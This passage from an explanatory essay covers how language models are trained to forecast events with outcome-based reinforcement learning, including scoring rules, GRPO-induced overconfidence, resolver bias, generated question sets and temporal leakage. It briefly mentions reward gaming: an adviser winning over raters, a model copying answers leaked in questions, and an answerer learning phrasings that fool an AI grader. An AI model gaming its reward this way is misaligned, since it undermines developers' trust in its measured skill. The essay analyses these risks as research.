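But Alexander also reports that some experts think there is nothing to explain, and there is a reasonable case for this view. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and people remember the surprises. Surprising outcomes on AI questions also tend to come together. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance, the chance that three or more happen is only about 1%. But if all ten depend on whether AI progress speeds up, there could be a 5% chance that all ten happen, and ten misses would then be little more evidence of poor forecasting than one.

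That could explain one bad year, but it is less convincing for errors in the same direction year after year, because forecasters could have corrected for them after the first few. A proper test would need all the forecasts about AI from those years, including those that were accurate or too optimistic. On the evidence so far, a good record on elections and share prices is a poor reason to trust a forecaster's low probability for an AI breakthrough.

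### Selecting forecasters and training them

A tournament scores forecasters without itself changing how they forecast, whereas outcome-based training uses the same kind of score to adjust a model's parameters. Many of the leading bots never had this training, so the bots' success is not proof that it works.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) says that an AI superforecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through the research. Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, and only if the model is strong to begin with. Winning bots used more research sources, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the others. The choice of model matters most, so a company can rise in the rankings by switching to a newer general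 model, without training anything on resolved questions.

Most winners combine several forecasts and then adjust the result for calibration. If a bot's past forecasts were too confident, for instance, its developer can move all new ones towards 50%. This uses past outcomes to adjust the forecasts but doesn't change the model's reasoning. Some companies train their own models. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, mixes its own trained models with commercial ones, so its position doesn't show how much the training contributed.

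The Good Judgment Project had to separate the same two things, because it selected its best volunteers and also taught some of them. Its researchers randomly assigned people to receive a short tutorial, and Tetlock and Gardner report that it improved accuracy by about 10%. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model with an otherwise identical version that has had the training. Turtel and colleagues did this with their news questions. Mantic, whose bot was fifth in the Cup in August, has also trained a model on resolved events.

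## A language model trained on resolved news events

In the January 2026 paper *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on resolved news events and compared it with the original. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers software for generating such training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba released in April 2025.

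### From a news archive to a label

For each training example, the researchers freeze a collection of English-language news at a cutoff date. A program then writes a yes-or-no question about a later event, using only information from before the cutoff. One question from the team's later comparison of scoring rules, with a cutoff of January 15, 2026, asks whether the US government would announce before March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. The answering model gets the question and news published up to the cutoff, reasons in writing, and then gives a probability.

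A separate language model, the resolver, reads news from after the cutoff and determines whether the event happened. *Future-as-Label* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resolver's parameters stay frozen during training, and it is never given the forecasts. The researchers discard any question it can't resolve with high confidence.

The shopping adviser could win over customers because they read its answers before rating them. The resolver never sees the answerer's output, so the answerer can't influence it in this way, and Turtel and colleagues conclude that the resolver's mistakes add noise but give the answerer nothing to exploit. However, these mistakes can also bias the probabilities the answerer learns. Suppose events of some kind have a 30% chance, and the resolver misses one in ten that happen because its archive has no report of them. Then only 27% of these questions get a "yes",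 and the answerer learns to say 27%. If the resolver instead gets 5% of all cases wrong, in both directions, the share of "yes" labels is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32%. These shifts are small, but more training data of the same kind won't remove them.

### One update, worked through

The answerer writes four responses to each question. Suppose their forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their rewards are their negative Brier scores of −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the responses "advantages" of −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26.

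The update makes a response's words more likely if the response has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. Here the update raises the probability of the reasoning that led to 0.8 and most sharply lowers that of the reasoning that led to 0.2.

Without the subtraction, all four rewards would be negative, and the update would push against every response, including the best. Comparing responses to the same question also removes the effect of the question's difficulty. As a small side effect, the subtraction shrinks the expected update to (G − 1)/G of its size, where G is the number of responses per question (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*). With four responses, the update is a quarter smaller but keeps its direction.

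Now suppose the event's true chance was only 30%. The update above then pushed the wrong way, because 0.8 was the worst of the four forecasts. Seven times in ten, though, the event doesn't happen and the advantages run in the opposite order:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average at a true chance of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
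| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by their chances, so the entry for 0.8 is 0.3 × 0.26 − 0.7 × 0.34 = −0.16. The forecasts 0.2 and 0.4 have equal entries because both are 0.1 away from the true probability of 0.3. With eleven questions like this one, there is about an 8% chance that most resolve "yes", in which case the updates on balance favour 0.8 over 0.2. With 51 questions, that chance falls to about one in 700.

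Real questions don't repeat, so the averaging only works if a habit of reasoning that helps on one question also helps on others. *Future-as-Label* used 5,120 training questions in batches of 32, so 160 updates covered them all once. It used the log score instead of the Brier score. Under the log score, the four advantages in the example would be −0.79, −0.10, +0.30 and +0.59 if the event happens.

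The score depends only on the final number, but the update changes the likelihood of every word before it. If the response that ended in 0.8 had misread an article, this update would still have encouraged the misreading. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) makes this objection to outcome rewards in general, since luck can make a guess score better than a careful forecast. Xu et al. add that training on a single known result may encourage a model to rationalise the result instead of reasoning from the evidence.

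One alternative is to reward the reasoning itself by checking it against a rubric, a list of criteria for good forecasting practice. This gives faster and more detailed feedback, but somebody has to decide what good practice is, so the score again depends partly on someone's opinion of the answer.

### How a routine step made forecasts overconfident

This way of comparing responses comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm developers first used for mathematics and programming. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues proved that this division can move a proper score's target.

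For an event with a true chance of 80%, consider three forecasts of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, their average advantages are −0.003, +0.007 and −0.003, so the correct forecast is favoured. Dividing by the standard deviation as well removes most of the extra penalty for overconfidence. The average advantages become −0.81, +0.17 and +0.64, and training now favours 0.9 most strongly.

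*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model with 14 billion parameters trained on questions from Polymarket. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. The model called the probability "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were in these extreme ranges, but some responses switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. Adding penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

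Bereket and Leskovec isolated the cause with made-up questions from 20 categories, each with a known rate of "yes" answers. With the division, the model ended up forecasting 1%, the lowest value available, for every category with a rate below 50%, and 99% for those above 50%. Without the division, its forecasts were well calibrated. The researchers then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Expected calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

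Forecasts from the two versions of Qwen3-4B were on the correct side of 50% about equally often, 67% and 68% of the time. Developers who only count right and wrong answers could therefore miss the problem. The problem is also self-reinforcing, since the bolder the forecasts become, the more the division favours still bolder ones.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in October 2026 with a much larger model. As training with the division went on, the model's probabilities got worse while its accuracy hardly changed. *Future-as-Label* leaves the division out.

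### Results against other models and the market

The 2025 study started from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released that January. Its first training set had 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with headlines from before a randomly chosen date while the question was open. Turtel and colleagues trained the model on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes. For their best result, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions and used a related algorithm, ReMax, that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's average. They then combined seven forecasts for each of 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

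| Forecaster in the 2025 study | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 (released December 2024) | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price at the time of the forecast | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model's lead over o1 was statistically significant but small, and probably came partly from combining seven forecasts. It was a good result at the time for a model of this size. However, the market's lead over the trained model was more than three times as large as the trained model's lead over o1.

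A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. To test for this, the researchers simulated buying one share on every question, on whichever side was priced below the model's forecast, and paying an extra cent for costs. The trained model made $52 on purchases of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were near 0 or 100 cents, the model did no better than chance against the market. The simulation used the last quoted price, at which a real trader might not have found a seller, so the profit is weaker evidence than the Brier scores.

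*Future-as-Label* tested its model on 500 questions generated by the same automatic process as the training questions, and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. All the test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later, after the last training forecast.

| Forecaster in *Future-as-Label* | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
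|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts from that model | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The Metaculus result matters more than the result on the generated questions, because a model could do well on the generated questions by learning the quirks of the program that wrote them or the resolver that settled them. The Metaculus set used neither. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

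However, the untrained model had plenty of room to improve. Its score of 0.247 was hardly better than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. The comparison also left out human forecasters and the leading commercial models, so it shows that training helped this model a lot but doesn't show that the result was among the best available.

### Starting from a stronger system

A bot from the forecasting company Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup without any such training. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic's March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, describes how the company then applied the method to its system. In that system, research agents gather and summarise material on a question. A second model reads the summary and describes weighted scenarios for when the event might happen, and the system uses them to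 calculate the chance that it happens before the deadline. Mantic trained only this second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, on about 10,000 questions with research prepared in advance.

The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025, and this version of the log score:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. This means the typical p (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to about 69%. Forecasting an 18.8% chance of "yes" every time, the rate of "yes" outcomes in the previous quarter's tournament, would have scored 22.3.

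Without the prepared research, the model had less evidence to learn to weigh. Training added only about 3 points instead of 7, and the score never reached the 38.6 that the full system had before training. This version also lacked the tools for describing scenarios, so the missing research may not explain the whole difference.

The trained model made different mistakes from the commercial ones, which makes it useful when forecasts are combined. Mantic's best combination of five forecasts used two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the last two released in the summer of 2025. Removing the trained model hurt the combination more than removing any other model except Grok 4.

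Mantic listed search during training as a next step, and other teams have since tried it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training, with filters to block later information. They report that it beat every frontier model they tested, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). But a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all of them. The market price, which the researchers hid from the models, scored 0.189.

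The questions were difficult because the researchers kept only those priced between 10% and 90%, and the filters sometimes rejected pages the model requested. Even so, a lead of 0.002 is little evidence of forecasting skill when the scores are close to those of coin-flipping. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the model answered at all rose from 79% to almost 100%.

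Ye and colleagues trained a model on questions about each event asked on several dates. The label stays the same while the available news changes, so 1,028 Polymarket events gave them 3,965 training forecasts. Questions often had more than two possible answers, and the Brier score summed the squared errors over all the answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. Training lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from July 2025, from 0.731 to 0.626. Training with only one date per event lowered it to 0.668. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, scored 0.624 with the same search tools. Using several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts, lowering the score by 0.072 when the question had more than two weeks left and by only 0.017 in the last three days.

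### Better numbers or better judgment

A model can improve its Brier score by getting better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, or by assigning more accurate probabilities while ranking the events in the same order. Most winning tournament bots get the second kind of improvement by applying a simple correction to their finished forecasts, without further training.

Turtel and colleagues published a comparison of five scoring rules in August 2026. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72.5% of the time. This rose to 75.1% after training on the Brier score and 74.1% after training on the log score. Adjusting the forecasts without changing their order can't change this figure, so the model got somewhat better at telling events apart. But that gain was modest compared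 with the improvement in calibration, where the error fell by about half.

Ye and colleagues separated the sources of improvement more directly. They had several models forecast from the articles the trained model had found and from those the untrained model had found. Forecasts based on the trained model's articles scored 0.011 to 0.016 better, whichever model made them. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. It was still 0.035 better when neither got any articles, so more than half of that advantage didn't depend on the articles. This looks more like better default probabilities than a deeper understanding of the news.

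Xu et al. therefore want outcome-based training compared with a separate calibrator that uses the same data and amount of computation. They cite one calibrator that outperformed training specifically for forecasting. *Future-as-Label* compares its model with repeated sampling and with a larger model, but not with a recalibrated version of the original. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to suspect that recalibration could have achieved part of the improvement from 0.247 to 0.179 with less computation.

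The choice of scoring rule made less difference. Besides the Brier and log scores, Turtel and colleagues tried the spherical score and two rules from the "beta" family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. The spherical rule and a beta rule that emphasises low probabilities both gave Brier scores of 0.168, close to the 0.165 from the two standard rules. The other beta rule, which emphasises probabilities near 50%, did worst, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. That isn't surprising, because only 28.5% of the test events happened, and a rule that gives little weight to errors at low probabilities does little to correct them.

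The researchers repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds. The small differences in overall score changed from seed to seed, but the two models kept making different kinds of error. The model trained on the log score gave forecasts with less random variation, while the one trained on the Brier score appeared to draw more information from the evidence. Averaging several forecasts removes random variation, so the Brier score may suit developers who plan to average, and the log score may suit those who will act on a single forecast. Mantic also found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because that score is bounded.

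### Market prices as labels

Using market prices as labels brings traders' beliefs back into the training target, but prices are less noisy than single outcomes and don't require a resolver or waiting for the event. Levy tried both prices and outcomes as labels in a thesis posted in June 2026.

For the price labels, Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, added a short news summary to each, and rewarded small Qwen2.5 models for matching the current price. With the price as m and the model's forecast as p, the reward was

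m × log p + (1 − m) × log(1 − p)

Each forecast's score is the log score it would get on average if the price were the true probability. After training on the questions once, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters averaged between −0.42 and −0.31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, averaged −0.62 when given the same summaries. Training took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

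Levy took the outcome labels from resolved questions on Manifold and Metaculus and let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which gave them a Brier score of 0.25.

Training on prices worked better than training on outcomes in Levy's experiments, which used small models and, for the price labels, only a few hundred questions. The two runs also differed in their questions and sources of information, and dividing by the standard deviation probably made the outcome run's results worse. The price run was scored by its agreement with prices, so a model that reproduced every mistake the traders made would have got the best possible score.

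How much those mistakes matter depends on the amount of training data. Consider a class of similar questions where the true chance is 30% but traders consistently say 35%. A model trained on prices learns 35%, and its squared error stays at 0.05² = 0.0025 however many questions it sees. A model that estimates the frequency from n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of

0.3 × 0.7 / n

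which is larger than 0.0025 for fewer than 84 questions and smaller for more. If the traders are off by ten points, outcomes overtake prices after 21 questions. If the traders have no shared bias, prices keep their advantage. This is a simplification, since a language model doesn't sort questions into neat classes, but it shows why prices can win in a small experiment and lose in a large one.

The 2025 study is consistent with this, because outcome labels worked there with 10,000 questions and a larger model. But traders' errors weren't yet the main obstacle. The market's Brier score was 0.151 and the trained model's was 0.190, so a model that matched the market's prices exactly would have forecast much better than the one trained on outcomes. To match them, it would have needed the traders' information, which a page of headlines doesn't contain.

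Levy has since switched to outcomes. A later essay, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, describes training DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model from 2025, with search tools that return only material from before the cutoff. On 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, the model's Brier score was still improving when training stopped. Levy still finds that price labels are more stable and produce gains faster on heavily traded questions, but those gains carried over poorly to other kinds of question. Levy guesses that popular markets attract so much published commentary that the model learns to look up other people's forecasts instead of making its own, which doesn't help with questions nobody has written about.

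## Fifty thousand questions made from news articles

Averaging out the luck in single outcomes takes thousands of resolved questions, and people don't write enough good ones. The Polymarket sets that Afifi and colleagues and Ye and colleagues trained on had only one or two thousand questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had language models write questions from news articles instead. The resulting dataset, OpenForesight, has 52,183 questions, and they used it to train a small forecasting model, OpenForecaster-8B.

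### The questions people write

Anyone can open a market on Manifold and bet play money on it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues counted between 1,000 and 6,000 resolved Manifold questions a month in the second half of 2024 (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). Some were like "Will I lift weights today?", and more than half had fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often discard questions with few forecasters, but this also removes sensible ones, especially those that resolve quickly.

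The topics are lopsided too. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench. Half came from a single database of armed conflicts, and each of those followed one of two templates. Another 914 came from Polymarket, and 468 of those were about sports. A model trained on such a mixture could become good at predicting sports and conflict statistics without learning much about anything else.

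Most market questions also have a yes-or-no answer, so a guess is right about half the time, and when it is right, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. If careful reasoning picks the correct side 60% of the time and careless reasoning 50%, a correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely after careful reasoning. If the question is who will become prime minister, careful reasoning might find the right name 30% of the time and careless reasoning 5%, a ratio of six. Yes-or-no questions can still separate the two, but it takes many more of them.

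### From article to question

Chandak and colleagues took their articles from CommonCrawl News, an archive that publishes a fixed snapshot of news sites every month. They used 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, read each article and wrote up to three questions that somebody could have asked before the event, along with resolution criteria and the answer. This example comes from a smaller set that the researchers made in the same way to guide development:

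| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025? |
| Background | Parliament is due to vote on the appointment. |
| Source that settles it | The Ukrainian parliament's official announcement |
| Form of the answer | The person's full name |
| Answer | Yulia Svyrydenko |

The answerer gets everything except the last row.

A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked that the article supported the answer, that the question was about the future, and that the answer was unambiguous and known by the publication date. If an article had several valid questions, the model picked the best one. It then rewrote any wording that revealed the answer, and a simple text search caught questions that still contained the answer.

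| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Write up to three questions per article | – | 744,963 |
| Drop invalid questions | 449,689 | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 138,014 | 157,260 |
| Rewrite hints and drop questions that still contain the answer | 6,760 | 150,500 |
| Drop questions with numerical answers | 88,221 | 62,279 |
| Drop questions that resolved before 2024 | 10,096 | 52,183 |

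Questions were most often invalid because the article didn't clearly settle them. The ban on numerical answers removed more than half of the questions left at that stage, so the model wasn't trained on open-ended questions about vote shares, prices or casualty figures. About 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places.

To check the labels, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the questions with their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly. The training set cost about $2,200 to make, or four cents a question.

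### How later information gets in

The researchers used a fixed archive because a web search can return later information even when it has a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. (A language model graded the pages. It agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.)

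One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war answers a 2021 question about whether one would break out by 2024.

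El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching on these questions therefore came from leaks.

A search engine's ranking can leak later information even if every page it returns is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Checking the pages' dates can't solve this problem. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoid it by saving what four search services return while a question is still open. When they repeated the same searches with date filters after the questions had resolved, the results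 made the outcome nearly explicit for up to 92% of the questions.

The selection of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions that have resolved, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for similar reasons. They recommend keeping a question only if the researcher could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of collection, though this worsens the shortage of questions.

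Finally, a question's wording may give the answer away. More than 40% of the questions that Llama 4 Maverick had selected for OpenForesight contained the answer, although the instructions forbade it. Other giveaways are harder to remove. One question in an earlier news-based dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from that dataset, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

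### Training with the hints left in

Leakage inflates test scores, but in training it can make the model itself worse, because the update rewards whatever produced the right answer, including copying it from the question. Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with the same settings but different questions. The copy trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, while the one trained on 30,000 questions without hints to the answer improved. A copy trained on only 10,000 fully filtered questions did better still.

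The researchers suspect that the model trained on unfiltered questions learned shortcuts that failed when the hints were missing, but they didn't test this directly. The 10,000 filtered questions all came from *Forbes*, so the source may have contributed to their advantage. The harm from leaving hints in is the more important finding, and *Curating the Future*, a later conference version of the paper, mentions it in the abstract.

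Some leaks probably remain in OpenForesight's training set, where an article supplied with a question may already report the answer. During training, the answerer received each question with up to five passages from news articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. This gap prevents leaks only if the date is right, and newspapers sometimes report events late. For the test questions, the researchers had a model with web search look up when each answer first became public. In about 30% of cases, the model's date differed from the question's by more than a month. The researchers used these dates to filter the test set but left the training set unfiltered because of the cost.

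### Rewarding a name and a probability

An open-ended question has no list of options to spread probabilities over. The answerer gives its best guess and the probability q that this guess is right, and Chandak and colleagues score the pair with an adapted Brier score:

score if right = 1 − (1 − q)²

score if wrong = −q²

Higher is better on this scale, and an answerer that claims no confidence in its guess gets 0. If the guess has a real chance c of being right, then

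expected score = c(2q − q²) − (1 − c)q²

= c² − (q − c)²

The answerer therefore scores best by giving the most likely answer and stating its true probability. But if that answer has only a 10% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.01, so giving it adds almost nothing to the score. When the researchers trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions.

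They solved this by adding one point for a correct guess. The expected reward then becomes

c + c² − (q − c)²

The new term doesn't contain q, so reporting the real chance is still best, but a guess with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.11 on average. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was also more accurate than the model trained on the adapted Brier score alone, and did equally well on that score. A model rewarded only for correct guesses got a negative score, which is worse than if it had reported zero confidence in every answer.

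### Results on events from May to August 2025

For the final test, the researchers made 302 questions from five news outlets that hadn't supplied any training articles. They checked these questions by hand and didn't look at any test scores until they had finished developing the model.

OpenForecaster-8B gave the right answer 33% of the time. It had a better adapted Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other large models. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, by about 25 percentage points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results show how much generated questions can help a small model but don't measure how well the best current systems forecast.

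OpenForecaster-8B did less well on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where gpt-oss-120b did far better. An experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests that training on one format carries over poorly to the other. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised its adapted Brier score on open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training also didn't improve the model's forecasts on Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 Metaculus questions to the final training set.

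This is consistent with yes-or-no questions giving a noisier reward. But the Manifold questions also went back five years, so the model may already have known many of the outcomes and learned little about forecasting from them.

Ye and colleagues later applied the recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, using new questions about events from August 2025 to February 2026. The model's ordinary multi-option Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark. On Polymarket questions it worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though the confidence intervals overlap. Their own method did better on both sets with far fewer events.

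The likely reason is that the recipe supplies the articles during training, while these tests required the model to do its own research. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4.

### Writing the question before the event

A question written before the event can't contain a hint from hindsight. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) automated this approach at the company FutureSearch. In autumn 2025, they gave AI agents with web access 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, as inspiration. The agents wrote 14,073 questions that would resolve by the end of the year, for instance whether New Zealand would formally recognise the State of Palestine. Other agents graded each question on quality, clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. The researchers kept only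 questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes. They disagreed on 131 questions, for which Claude Opus 4.5 served as a tiebreaker. A human expert then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions, and found that the automatic resolver had made four mistakes. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions it should have annulled because nobody could settle them properly. In total, three of the 100 questions needed annulling. After a standard adjustment for the small sample, the researchers estimated these rates:

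| Problem | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Question needs annulling | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Resolver makes a mistake | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The interval for the automatic questions just includes 8%, so they are probably clearer than the human ones, but we would need a larger sample to be confident. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the automatic questions were somewhat harsher, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

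The resolver had the most trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that it hadn't happened. The reliable way to check is to search the sanctions database, but current agents are bad at using forms and search boxes.

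Missed events like this one would bias a model trained on the labels. But of the two wrong answers in the human-checked sample, one should have been yes and the other no, so there is no evidence of a strong overall bias.

Skill also seems to improve scores on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini 0.155, while using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored 0.207. The drawback is that Bosse and colleagues had to wait more than three months to get labels for 1,499 questions, whereas every OpenForesight question had its answer from the start.

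### What more questions don't fix

OpenForesight's questions are limited to topics its news sources cover. *Forbes* supplied 44% of the articles and the *Hindustan Times* 32%, partly because Reuters, the Associated Press and other major outlets block the archive's crawler. The dataset therefore has its own biases, though it avoids the heavy focus on sports and cryptocurrency found on betting sites.

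News articles also report events more often than non-events. Paleka and colleagues note that a newspaper may report that schools are closing in Nevada, but is unlikely to report that schools in Washington are staying open. The Ukrainian example has the same problem, because asking who will be confirmed as the new prime minister by 17 July implies that somebody will be. A forecaster a month earlier would first have had to work out whether there would be a change. A model trained only on questions like this gets little practice at judging how often nothing happens. The yes-or-no questions from Metaculus provide some of that practice, but they make up less than 4% of the training set.

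Another weakness is that a language model grades the answers. During training, Qwen3-4B checks whether the answerer's guess means the same as the recorded answer, so "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" both count. Unlike Turtel and colleagues' resolver, this grader reads the guess, so the answerer could in principle learn phrasings that the grader wrongly accepts.

To guard against this, Chandak and colleagues used a different model, Llama 4 Scout, to grade the test. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and they were right more than 95% of the time in a manual check. The answers are also names of only one to three words, which leave little room for persuasion, so this is probably a minor problem here.

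The dataset also goes out of date. Its articles end in April 2025, and a newer model's original training data may cover the same events, in which case the questions partly test recall. Qwen3's original training data may also contain some of the answers. The questions start in January 2024, and Qwen3's developers don't give a cutoff date. Prompts asking the model for one usually return October 2023 or June 2024.

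*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a partial memory of an outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to the perfect score of 0 that full knowledge would bring.

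Developers often check whether a model remembers the answers by comparing its scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older ones. Models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff, so a better score on older events doesn't prove they remember the answers.

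Chandak and colleagues expected their dataset to become outdated and published the method so that others can run it on newer articles. A training set of this size costs about $2,200, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding suitable articles may be harder, because more news sites have blocked crawlers since 2025. Paleka and colleagues also found that developers were releasing models sooner and sooner after their knowledge cutoffs, which leaves fewer months of news that a new model wasn't trained on.

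## Coins that are revealed later and later

Questions made from news articles can be labeled immediately because the answers have already been published. A developer who wants good ten-year forecasts has no such archive and must wait ten years for labels. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, showed that long delays slow learning and can also make the usual way of finding the best forecaster fail. The researchers wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run, but their main example uses only coins.

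### A gambler who keeps taking the lead

A forecaster gives the chance that a fair coin will land heads, then sees how it lands. It predicts the second coin ten times before seeing it land, the third a hundred times, and the k-th 10^(k−1) times. Each prediction gets its own squared-error penalty, as in the Brier score. The forecaster has no clues about how any coin will land, so the correct forecast is always 50%.

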